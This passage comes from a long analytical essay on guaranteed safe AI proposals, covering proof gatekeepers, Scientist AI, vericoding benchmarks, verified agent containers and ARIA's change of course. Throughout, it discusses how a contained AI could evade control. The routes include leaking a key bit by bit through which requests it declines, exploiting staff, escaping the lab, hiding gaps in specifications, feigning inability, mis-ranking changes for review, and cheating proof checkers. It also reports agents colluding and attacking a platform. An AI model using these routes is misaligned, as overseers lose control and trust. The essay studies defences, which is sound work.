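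Omohundro would instead put a gatekeeper between the AI and its actions. In the comments on Ammann's post, Omohundro wrote that the AI "can do whatever computations it wants" but must produce a solution and a proof that it meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof before letting the solution affect the world. This check happens before anyone uses a design the AI submits, or during operation if the AI controls a machine.

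This answers the objection about weights, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the AI behind the gatekeeper, which still needs to be contained. For example, a gatekeeper on one DNA synthesis machine can't stop the AI from emailing someone who owns an older machine without a gatekeeper.

Omohundro recognised that such proofs depend on a model of the attacker. Proofs about the software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the intended digital channels, but if it can also attack physically, the proof must cover that kind of attack and requires a model of the device. The 2011 slides had already tied proofs to the accuracy of a model, so this clarifies a long-held view.

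A programmer who replied to Omohundro under Dickson's post described a harder case. Someone could prove that a program never overruns its own memory, but it is unclear how anyone would prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would need to cover every server the program might contact. Forbidding the program from contacting anything would be much simpler, but the programmer noted that this would bring back the old problems of boxing.

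Hatfield-Dodds's last argument in the talk was that a short loop can turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent. A user can ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, run the commands, and ask again. Omohundro agreed that this was a danger and offered the same remedy, infrastructure that a powerful AI can't subvert. Omohundro thought regulation would be simpler if powerful AIs needed trillion-dollar data centres, but recent results with small models suggested that an AI on a phone might be able to cause harm. If so, a laboratory that contained its own generator perfectly would still have to worry about generators run by others.

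### Ammann's reply: accurate without being exact

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is the most detailed reply. Ammann published it in early 2025, less than a year after the position paper. She wrote it mostly in the first person singular and named no co-author. She thanked Dalrymple for discussions that informed it, but said the post didn't represent everyone who had signed the position paper.

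Ammann denied that guaranteed safe AI promises "100% safety". Its guarantees are about a model, and no model is perfect. She argued that they can still be useful if the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps more. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

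Here is how that works for the tank. Engineers fit a drain that can remove two units per step, and let a negative u mean draining. They replace d ≥ 0 with d ≥ −0.5, which allows for up to half a unit of rain. The generator proposes

u = min(1, 9.5 − x).

Then x + u ≤ 9.5, so the next level is at most 9.5 + 0.5 = 10. The proof holds even though the model doesn't predict when it will rain.

The engineers don't need to know the exact water level either. If the gauge can be wrong by up to 0.2, they can replace 9.5 − x with 9.3 minus the reading, and the same bound holds. This is a fair answer to Dickson's argument that guarantees need detailed and complete data about the starting conditions.

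Somebody still has to know that no more than half a unit of rain ever falls in one step. If 0.7 falls when x + u is 9.5, the level reaches 10.2. To be safe, the engineers could allow for three units, but then no controller would pass, because three units of rain in every step would eventually overwhelm a drain that removes two. The model has to cover all the rain that can actually fall and still allow a proof. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, called it "risible" to claim that this is feasible without the result being empty. That's too strong for a tank, but it may be right for the threats Dickson had in mind.

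Ammann's boldest example is one of those threats, a harmful virus. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 had covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann answered that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to pair every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells and check that no pair lets the virus in. Each check involves only a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. Ammann accepts that some helpful gene therapies would fail this test.

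This calculation is far smaller, but whether it is sound depends on the details. Herpes simplex needs four of its own proteins working together to enter a cell, so a test of whether any single protein is enough might miss it. A stricter test, which Ammann also considers, could flag every viral protein that binds to a human one, but she notes that it would also flag many useful drugs. She proposes developing an antibody against each flagged protein and refusing to make any sequence for which no antibody works, but admits that the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities. Even if it worked, a virus that kills wheat could pass, because the specification covers only human infection.

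### Which AIs the proposal is for, and why they need containing

Ammann limits guaranteed safe AI to AIs within a range of capability. The range starts above AIs that could significantly help rogue actors cause large-scale harm, and it excludes AIs that could discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. Ammann doesn't explain the upper limit, but without it, an AI could know of a physical effect that people don't and exploit it in a plan that passed every check, because the effect would be missing from every world model people could write.

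Tegmark and Omohundro did not include this upper limit in their 2023 paper, where they wrote that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". That is true of mathematics, but by setting the limit, Ammann concedes that people may be wrong about what is physically impossible for a sufficiently capable AI.

Ammann gives three reasons why AIs within this range may be too dangerous to use directly. They may be able to model and exploit human psychology, to copy themselves out of the laboratory and spread like malware, and to do research and improve themselves without help. The last ability could make a single escape catastrophic. An AI could do all of this while working on a good design, so the dangers don't depend on anyone using a bad one.

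Her remedy is containment, and she writes that guaranteed safe AI is concerned with "building a high security containment solution" for the AI while still getting useful information out of it. In a footnote, she compares this with AI control, which studies how to use AIs safely even if they are trying to do harm. She says both approaches try to contain and use powerful systems without necessarily aligning them.

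The position paper's first diagram had already shown the AI inside containment, but the 2024 definition did not include containment. In 2025 Ammann described it as the purpose of the whole approach. On this account, people can use an AI they don't trust because they have contained it and accept only verified products from it. This differs greatly from Omohundro's 2023 comment that people needn't be concerned with the AI's own properties.

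However, Ammann describes only one part of the container, Dalrymple's uniqueness requirement. Under it, the AI can only give the one allowed answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information per request. She doesn't explain how to isolate the computers or protect the staff.

Those bits accumulate over repeated requests. If operators would become suspicious when the AI declined more than 5 per cent of requests, it could still send up to about 0.29 bits per request on average by choosing which ones to decline. Over a thousand requests, that is 286 bits, enough for a 256-bit key. A commenter on Ammann's post inferred that people would also have to limit how many times they use the AI. The commenter added that nobody knows how many hostile bits a person can safely read, and that reading a thousand in a minute may be worse than reading a thousand over a year.

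Another commenter asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. If the answer was to use such AIs only where someone can prove that a solution is safe and unique, the commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would cover. The post contains no estimate. Ammann had already excluded problems that depend on what particular individuals do, as well as chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. She thought electricity grids, supply chains and research processes were better candidates.

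In the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple assigned the job of helping to write the world model to copies of a frontier model limited to roughly human level. Ammann instead wanted narrow systems trained in the modelling language, with human experts in charge and world models that people could ideally audit in full. She wrote that full automation would expose people to the AI's mistakes or scheming. This is the clearest limit on the no-trust claim in the replies, because Ammann didn't think a checker could remove the need to trust whoever writes the world model, as it can for a proof.

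### If there is a guarantee, why monitor?

In reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds mainly objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when asked why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds admitted that these were often different advocates. But Ammann's post does some of both, since she recommends the approach for electricity grids and also calls it a promising pathway for problems "that are likely critical for the survival of humanity".

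She tries to connect the two by arguing that secure grids and bug-free software would leave a rogue AI fewer ways to do damage, and that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage. This is a reasonable case for the work, but it gives no guarantee to a company whose main product is a chatbot.

Hatfield-Dodds was also the critic who wrote that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The conditional reading of "guarantee" survives this, and monitoring can even make the guarantee stronger. Write M for "the model is right" and S for "the system stays safe". The proof establishes

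M → S.

Now add a monitor and a backup. Write D for "the monitor catches any departure from the model in time, and the backup then keeps the system safe". The engineers can now claim

(M or D) → S.

The second statement asserts safety in more circumstances than the first, so the monitor is pointless only if M is certain. But D is also a claim about the world, and monitoring the monitor would raise the same questions.

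One of Ammann's examples supports Hatfield-Dodds's position, perhaps unintentionally. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber. She suggests that a monitor could detect differences and switch to a backup. The assurance would then come from comparing the model with measurements, which is ordinary engineering. Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar recommendation in August 2024, which was to extend current techniques with formal verification where it works, without calling the result a guarantee.

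Some people who work on the approach also doubted its name. One of them commented under Ammann's post that the approach supplies a few layers of "swiss cheese", each with holes that other layers have to cover, and that if people agree on this then "guaranteed-safe ai is a misnomer". Ammann replied that she didn't think of it that way. For the generator, the name matters less than what people include in the system. Hatfield-Dodds argued in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people around it. Those people include the staff who run the generator, and according to Ammann, they may be among the first parts of the system that the generator could exploit.

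## Non-agentic generators, verified code and verified containers, 2025 to 2026

Ammann wanted a high-security container for the AI but described only a small part of one. Over the next two years, researchers addressed the problem of the dangerous generator in different ways. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2024 position paper, wanted to train an AI that has no goals of its own. Tegmark kept the untrusted generator and the small checker, and measured how well existing models could write verified programs. Royce Moon and Lav Varshney proved properties of the software through which the AI acts, without changing the AI itself.

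### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system that would predict events without trying to bring them about. They argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only answer questions with probabilities. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

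The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

(how simple the theory is) × (how well it predicts the data).

Each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves the first factor, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and his co-authors expect this to count against theories with a hidden agenda, since the agenda takes extra bits to describe. Dalrymple had hoped that a similar penalty would suppress hidden messages. Both proposals rely on GFlowNets.

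One use for such a predictor is as a guardrail, a gatekeeper that checks another AI's actions during operation. Suppose an AI agent proposes to fill the tank to the top overnight. The records fit two theories. According to one, with weight 0.9, the tank has a lid and can't overflow. According to the other, with weight 0.1, it has no lid and will overflow if it rains, which happens on half of all nights. The probability of an overflow is

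0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

If people accept a risk of at most 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action. An AI that had settled on the likelier theory would have put the risk at zero and let the agent go ahead. The guardrail would treat ambiguous instructions the same way. If it were unclear whether a rule against "flooding the cellar" covered a damp floor, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the action breaks the rule on any plausible reading.

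So people would not have to write a complete formal specification, but they would lose the checkable certificate, because no 350-line program can confirm that 0.05 is correct. Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. People who don't trust one very capable AI would therefore be relying on another, and the case for relying on the guardrail depends on how they trained it.

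### What its training has to be like

The most important condition is that training must not depend on what happens after people use the predictions. Suppose a water company trains an AI to forecast demand and rewards it whenever a forecast comes true. The AI can earn the reward by forecasting well or by publishing forecasts that lead people to use the predicted amount of water. The same problem arises if the company keeps whichever version of the AI forecast most accurately while in use. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed dataset, with an objective set in advance.

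The system must also learn the difference between "someone wrote that the tank has a lid" and "the tank has a lid". Current language models learn to continue human text, and Bengio thinks they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation as a result. In the new design, most text enters the data as a record that a particular person made a claim, and the system has to estimate whether the claim is true.

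Every question should have exactly one right answer, for much the same reason that Dalrymple wanted certificates of uniqueness. An AI with several equally correct answers could choose the one that serves some purpose of its own. This can happen when a question assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is

P(X and Y) / P(X),

which is 0/0 if X can't happen, and then any answer fits the training objective. The guardrail should therefore reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises. Finally, the system should keep no memory from one question to the next, since an agent needs some lasting record of its goals.

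Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the case for this kind of training into a theorem:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Suppose all the networks that training could start from are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

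They prove the inequality, but they only argue that C and R are small. R should be small because a serious catastrophe needs many false assurances that fit together. If a plan needs 20 false approvals, and each has an independent one in ten chance of occurring, the chance of getting all 20 is one in 10^20. This argument is weaker if the errors have a common cause. A predictor that fails to recognise one kind of toxin might give all 20 false approvals, and R could then be far larger than the multiplication suggests. C should be small because the training never rewards a network for what its predictions cause, so only an accident could push it towards the dangerous ones.

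The theorem also measures danger by what the data support rather than by what is true, so a flood caused by rain that the data never recorded is outside the guarantee, as it was for the tank controller. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse by people, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. The plan for separating claims from facts so far lists requirements but has no working algorithm. Bengio and his co-authors also accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so nobody could ask it about them.

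In this version, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. Dalrymple's sample specification likewise ignored harm that would have happened anyway. But a limit on how much the odds may grow permits very different increases in risk. If the odds may grow by half, the guardrail allows the probability of harm to rise from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent, but also from 50 to 60 per cent.

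This response to generator risk goes furthest towards removing the danger at its source. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with older proposals to contain a superintelligence that already has its own aims. They want to train the contained AI so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. If that worked, running the generator would be much safer. But the approach abandons the no-trust claim, because the generator's character now matters a great deal, and the argument covers only AIs trained by these rules. The short-term version of the guardrail is an ordinary language model with some extra training, and its designers say it is not perfectly reliable.

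Scientist AI's designers acknowledge that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action, as Hatfield-Dodds had warned. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that similar mathematics could turn the predictor into an agent that keeps the guarantees. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said critics worried that the approach would be less solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

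### Vericoding

Bengio and his co-authors had warned in 2025 against asking an untrusted agent to help design safe superintelligence, because it might propose code with back doors that nobody can detect. Tegmark would accept the code if it came with a proof. He said in his 2025 talk that if Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, nobody would put Bengio on board to steer. They would ask him to write the algorithm as a program, and then verify the program.

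Tegmark calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in plain English and hopes the result works. As in the 2023 plan, people write the specification, AI writes the program and the proof, and a checker of about 300 lines tests the proof. Tegmark also conjectured that AIs will be able to turn more of their knowledge into code as they become more intelligent.

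Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how much of this current models could do. Tegmark was one of the co-authors. They collected 12,504 specifications for Dafny, Lean and Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires that

value(result) = value(first) + value(second),

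and that the result contain only zeros and ones. The AI has to supply the adding program and the proof.

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine commercially available models five attempts on most tasks and returned the checker's error messages after each failure. They left out tasks that failed their quality checks and reported separately on 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

| Language | Tasks (approx.) | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
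|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,300 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,200 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,400 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

In the talk, Tegmark quoted the figures in the last column, which are higher than any single model achieved. However, taking whichever model's answer passes is a fair way to use a checker.

The high Dafny score comes with a larger trusted base. Dafny and Verus hand most of the logic to an automatic solver, so the AI has much less work to do than it would in Lean. Anyone who relies on a Dafny result has to trust Dafny and its solver, which are vastly bigger than the 300-line checker in Tegmark's talk.

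Newer systems do better on some tests. DafnyBench is an easier test, which supplies the program and specification and asks the AI only to fill in missing hints for the proof. The best result was 68 per cent in June 2024, and Bursuc and colleagues measured 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro with repeated repairs. On 250 harder problems from programming competitions, the AxDafny system wrote verified programs for 56.4 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 in a single attempt.

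Comparisons between languages are less certain because the original benchmark's tasks differ by language. *AlgoVeri* uses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent of them in Dafny, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't apply to every kind of program.

### Programs that meet the wrong specification

When Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the successful answers, they found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the originals. In those cases the models had solved the tasks as written, sometimes with trivial programs, but not the tasks people had in mind. Bursuc and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, though they did have to block models from telling the checker to skip a proof or replacing a requirement with one that is always true, which they do count as cheating.

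AI translated many of these specifications from other languages or from ordinary documentation, and another AI helped judge the translations. The objection from the 2023 forum thread, that the safety problem moves to whichever AI writes the specification, therefore applies to part of the benchmark.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives an example of such a translation going wrong. A specification should have required pairs of numbers whose greatest common divisor is 1. The AI's version required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3. A generator could attach a valid proof to a program that returns this pair.

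Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found that a high success rate in verification can be weak evidence that code is correct. They reproduced an earlier system for writing verified code and ran it on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those accepted contained no requirement on their output, so Dafny had confirmed little more than that they would run and stop. The problem is mostly in how people report such results, since the earlier system's example prompt had no such requirement either.

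Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications can easily produce such failures, though some may have other causes. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a verified program can return 0 when given 5, 3 and 7.

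A specification can also define the right answer but omit another important requirement. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified programs on the original competition tests. Only 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory, partly because Dafny's translation into Python is slow. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications had no time limit. With a similar specification, a tank controller would pass verification even if it computed the right pump setting an hour late.

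Tools can find some of these gaps mechanically. *DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it but give different outputs for the same valid input. Anyone can confirm the weakness by running the two programs on that input, without trusting the tool that found them. A specification is strong if no such pair exists. This is close to the uniqueness that Dalrymple wanted, since a strong specification leaves the generator no choice of outputs in which to hide a message. The generator could still hide one in the program's text or running time. A strong specification can also be wrong. If a program is meant to return the largest number in a list, "always return 0" is the wrong specification, even though it allows exactly one output for every list.

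None of these checks restricts what the AI does while it writes the program, so generator risk is the same under vericoding as under the 2023 plan.

### Proving the container

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, promise safety guarantees "independent of alignment", almost the same phrase that Tegmark and Omohundro used about proofs, but their theorem is about the container. An AI agent usually consists of a language model and a framework, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. If the model requests a file, for example, the framework reads it and returns the contents. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework with the same basic loop as larger ones such as LangChain.

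They proved that, whatever the AI requests,

1. the framework reads files only inside an approved folder;
2. it calls only tools on an approved list;
3. it stops after a fixed maximum number of steps.

The proof makes no assumption about the AI's behaviour. In the Dafny model, the AI is a procedure with nothing inside it, which may return any of the permitted kinds of request at any time. The theorem then has the form

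for every reachable state s and every request a, the resulting event e obeys the policy.

Suppose the approved folder contains the tank's records, and the AI requests a password file from somewhere else. The framework blocks the request, so e is "nothing happens", which obeys the policy. The proof has to cover this case whether the AI asked by mistake or was planning a theft.

Moon and Varshney first prove that a simple abstract machine obeys the policy. They then prove that every step of a detailed model of PocketFlow matches a step the simple machine could take. If the two start in matching states, they stay matched after every step, so the policy holds for as long as the AI runs. Dafny then compiles the verified code into Python. The resulting gatekeeper works during operation, much like Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences, and the AI never has to supply a proof.

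Running the generator inside the verified framework addresses part of the risk it poses. The generator could not read the password file while looking for its three-line proof, provided the framework was its only way to reach the file.

Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and they assume it rather than prove it. That assumption needs its own evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that many of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent that finds a bug in Python, the operating system or the hardware may be able to act without sending the framework a request. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for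 nearly a decade, and they recommend running a verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox so that an agent would have to defeat both.

The trusted base also includes the policy, the Dafny verifier and compiler, the mapping between the models, and a small piece of code that turns the AI's output into a request. It excludes the AI and its training. The model does not cover timing and side channels, which can leak information through how a computer runs.

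The proof also doesn't cover the content of permitted actions. If email is an approved tool, the framework may send a message that blackmails an engineer, because the policy checks the name of the tool, not the meaning of the text. Moon and Varshney say that they do not cover deception or manipulation. The strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. A framework that lets the AI run any command on the computer could satisfy its policy and prevent almost nothing. The theorem-proving AI in the 2024 position paper might need only one action, submitting a proof, so it would suit this method better than an AI that plans an electricity grid.

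Moon and Varshney cite Dalrymple on the difficulty of building formal models and specifications, which they describe as a missing piece of the guaranteed safe AI programme, and they offer an AI system to do the work. Claude models wrote the specifications, the models of the framework and the proofs. To stop the AI from writing a specification that just describes what the code already does, Moon and Varshney hid the code from it while it derived the safety properties. They also required Dafny to reject two deliberately damaged versions of each proof.

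These precautions did not catch everything. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the system with the code visible. On one of their two test workflows, the safety policy template had no place for the kind of data the workflow used, and the AI left the corresponding record empty. A rule such as "every recorded file is in the approved folder" is true of an empty record, so Dafny accepted the proof and would have done so whatever files the agent read. Moon and Varshney propose another check to confirm, before the final proof, that each rule applies to something the framework can do.

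## ARIA's change of course and second thesis, 2025 to 2026

ARIA had planned to fund its own generator, an AI that would write controllers and certificates inside a secure facility. In November 2025 it cancelled the £18 million grant for that work and decided to spend more on modelling and proof tools that any AI could use. Six months later Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published version 2.0 of the thesis. She kept the proof checker and the human audits but dropped the aim of building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, and she did not require anyone to contain the generator.

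### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase

Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. The grant was meant to develop the machine-learning skills that his workflow needed. He now expected many of those skills to appear soon in ordinary commercial models, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable.

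ARIA had already funded a first phase that gave up to five teams three and a half months to prepare full proposals. Shortly before the final deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" the chief executive agreed.

Dalrymple's reason was about capability, but a commercial model that writes good proofs can replace only the skill that the grant would have bought, not the secure facility. His call for machine-learning teams had required the generator to be used only in a secure box. When ARIA cancelled the grant, it also gave up the part of the programme that was supposed to provide that box. Dalrymple did not discuss this in the interview. The programme would now depend on models that AI companies train and run under whatever limits those companies set.

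His approach to secrecy changed too. In 2024 he had wanted strict measures to stop the programme's machine-learning results from spreading, because those results would make misuse easier. He now planned to release the proof tools as open source, partly so that frontier companies could train their next models with them. The two policies are consistent, because proof tools are less obviously dangerous than new training methods. Releasing the tools still carries some risk, since when a proof that a program is secure fails, the point of failure may show an attacker how to break in.

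### What a proof kernel can reject

Dalrymple thought the tools would give AI companies a better way to score models during training. A model scored on tests may learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. He argued that feedback from a trusted proof kernel is much harder to exploit, because the model has to prove its program correct in every case, not only the tested ones.

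His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids and water systems once used dedicated wires to connect their equipment, and many of those connections now run over the internet. Suppose such a firewall protects the controls of the tank's pump, and should accept messages only from addresses on a list. The older and still common system of internet addresses has about 4.3 billion of them. A hostile generator writes a firewall that also accepts one address of its own. A million tests with different random addresses have only about a 0.02 per cent chance of including that one. The kernel, by contrast, demands a proof that

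for every message m, accepts(m) → source(m) is on the list.

The extra address makes this statement false, so a sound kernel will reject every proof the generator submits.

But the kernel can't reject a bad statement. A firewall that blocks all messages satisfies this one, because it never accepts anything. The engineers can close that gap by requiring the firewall to accept a message if and only if its source is on the list. A worse gap is that the sender writes the source address on the message, so an attacker can write a false one. A forged command to start the pump would then pass through a firewall that has a correct proof. To prevent this, the engineers have to anticipate forgery and write a specification that requires something the attacker can't forge, such as a cryptographic signature.

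A model trained on the first version of the specification would get the maximum score for blocking everything. So although Dalrymple was right that a kernel is harder to exploit than a set of tests, the advantage depends on people checking the specifications used in training. In Vempaty and colleagues' results, most of the accepted programs had no requirement on their output, which shows how easily people can neglect this check.

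Training would also reward a model for finding a bug in the kernel, since a proof of "false" would solve every task. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA predicted that AI-driven proof search would relentlessly find flaws in proof checkers. It offered to fund a verified kernel designed to withstand an AI that submits fraudulent proofs.

### From gatekeepers to hardened infrastructure

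In version 2.0, dated May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, which is why ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. And "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow" had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The original plan needed a consensus because a gatekeeper restrains only the AIs whose developers use it. ARIA had hoped to show that companies could offer AI more safely than through a general-purpose chatbot, with quantitative guarantees for each application. Early in 2026 it cancelled the next round of funding for such applications in physical systems. According to the programme page, AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", where dual-use means useful for both good and harm. If criminals can use a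 dangerous model directly, they have no reason to go through a gatekeeper.

A water company can install a verified firewall without waiting for an international agreement, and the firewall works against attacks by any AI, including an uncontained one. Omohundro had argued for much the same strategy in 2024, proposing to secure infrastructure against AIs that were already loose.

The new plan is more practical than the old one, but it covers less. A gatekeeper was supposed to check everything a deployed AI did, whereas a firewall affects only the messages that pass through it. In the call, ARIA limits its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which work by sending data to a machine. It excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or use physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of all cyberattacks,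 so even perfect proofs for all the world's software would leave more than half of the cost in place. That remainder includes attacks that begin by deceiving an employee, which a persuasive AI might do very well.

HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, built formally verified control software for vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. The software included seL4, a small operating-system kernel (different from a proof kernel). But verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

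Ammann compares this kind of pace with how much code AI agents can now write. In her example, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take a skilled person two to 17 weeks. She wants AI to speed up the proofs as well as the code, beginning with cybersecurity and moving on to hardware, energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The main controller and backup from the first thesis remain one possible design for these later systems.

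### What the new thesis asks people to trust

Ammann plans a shared database in which many AI agents store models, specifications and proofs. If agents were required to supply a proof with anything they added, every stored theorem would be guaranteed true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". This is a narrow form of the claim that the AI need not be trusted, since people would still have to trust the checker and the axioms, though not the agent that found the proof.

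A faulty checker could do more damage in a shared database than in a single project. If a bug let one agent store a proof of "false", every other agent could use that entry to prove any statement. The database checks facts only when it adds them, so the bad entry would stay until somebody rechecked the old entries with a repaired checker.

A theorem called "true" may depend on an assumption it doesn't state. The database can store the theorem that the tank never overflows if d ≥ 0, or it can hold d ≥ 0 as an axiom and store only the theorem that the tank never overflows. In the second case, an engineer who reads only the theorem could easily miss the condition.

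Ammann deals with this problem in her section on how people and AI should work together. As AI produces more proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit carefully. This means trusting human judgement about the world. AI agents might write a million lines of code and proof for a firewall without anybody needing to read them, but somebody still has to notice that senders can forge addresses, and better proof search doesn't make that easier.

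For scientific models, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, Ammann suggests that the tools may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This is a much weaker test, because a model whose parts all assume that a tank has a lid is consistent even if the tank has no lid.

Ammann discusses the AI itself near the end, in a list of open questions. She writes that the approach assumes AI agents can greatly help with formal methods "without needing to be blindly trusted", and adds that how much people can gain from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". Both statements are about the AI's role in producing the work. Tegmark and Omohundro had written in 2023 that people could validate proofs regardless of whether the AI was aligned. Ammann doesn't deny that, but she no longer treats alignment as irrelevant to the approach as a whole.

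She doesn't explain why alignment should affect the gain if a checker tests every proof, but a hostile AI could still reduce it. It can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, but it can pretend that it is unable to find a difficult proof, or propose specifications with carefully hidden gaps. Reviewers might need an hour to read a specification if they expect only honest mistakes, but a day if they suspect deliberate traps. They would then get through about an eighth as much work, even though the proofs are equally valid.

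That point concerns how useful the AI is, not whether it is safe to run. In version 2.0, Ammann does not repeat the warnings about manipulation and escape that she gave in her 2025 reply to critics.

Elsewhere in the thesis, Ammann imagines a world where AI "can be trusted to operate" in settings that now need human oversight at every step, because its products carry quantitative guarantees. The trust here is in a finished product, such as a controller for a power grid. It depends on the checker, the specification and the assumptions being right, and on the proof applying to the system that people install. Ammann treats the last condition as an open problem. A buyer who took no part in the verification needs good reason to believe that the seller's proof applies to the product being sold. She mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing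 the confidential details behind it, but says that such methods need further work.

### Whether models will stay steerable

Ammann says the programme will keep monitoring how well alignment methods work as AI advances, and whether it should assume that frontier models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so most of that period falls after it ends. Ammann hopes that other people will then use its tools to build the most important applications.

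Her question is as close as version 2.0 comes to discussing generator risk, but she doesn't define "reasonably steerable" or describe what ARIA would do if the answer were no. If models stopped following instructions reliably in 2028, every proof a sound checker had already accepted would still be valid, and the verified firewalls would keep working. But people would have trouble getting new specifications, repairs and proofs from those models, and running the models at all might be dangerous.

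### Auditing the work of many agents

Ammann's goal is for a small human team to "reliably steer, audit, and trust" the work of a much larger fleet of agents. The amount of work makes this difficult. If agents propose 400 changes to a specification each day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the team needs 100 hours of review a day, or more than 12 people working full time. Ammann wants software that directs people's attention to where it is most needed. If it picked out the 40 most important changes, one person could review them in a ten-hour day.

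Someone or something then has to choose the 40. If an AI ranks the changes, a hostile one could put the change that removes rain from the model in 41st place. Ammann doesn't say how people would check the ranking.

Her auditing tools would also look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Some of their findings would be useful even if the AI behind them were untrustworthy. If an AI reports that a full tank overflows with half a unit of rain, people can confirm this with one line of arithmetic. If it reports no problems, they have nothing to check and can't tell whether it searched thoroughly and found none or is hiding one. They would have more reason to rely on such a report if several differently trained AIs had searched, or if the tool had searched every case and supplied a proof that it had.

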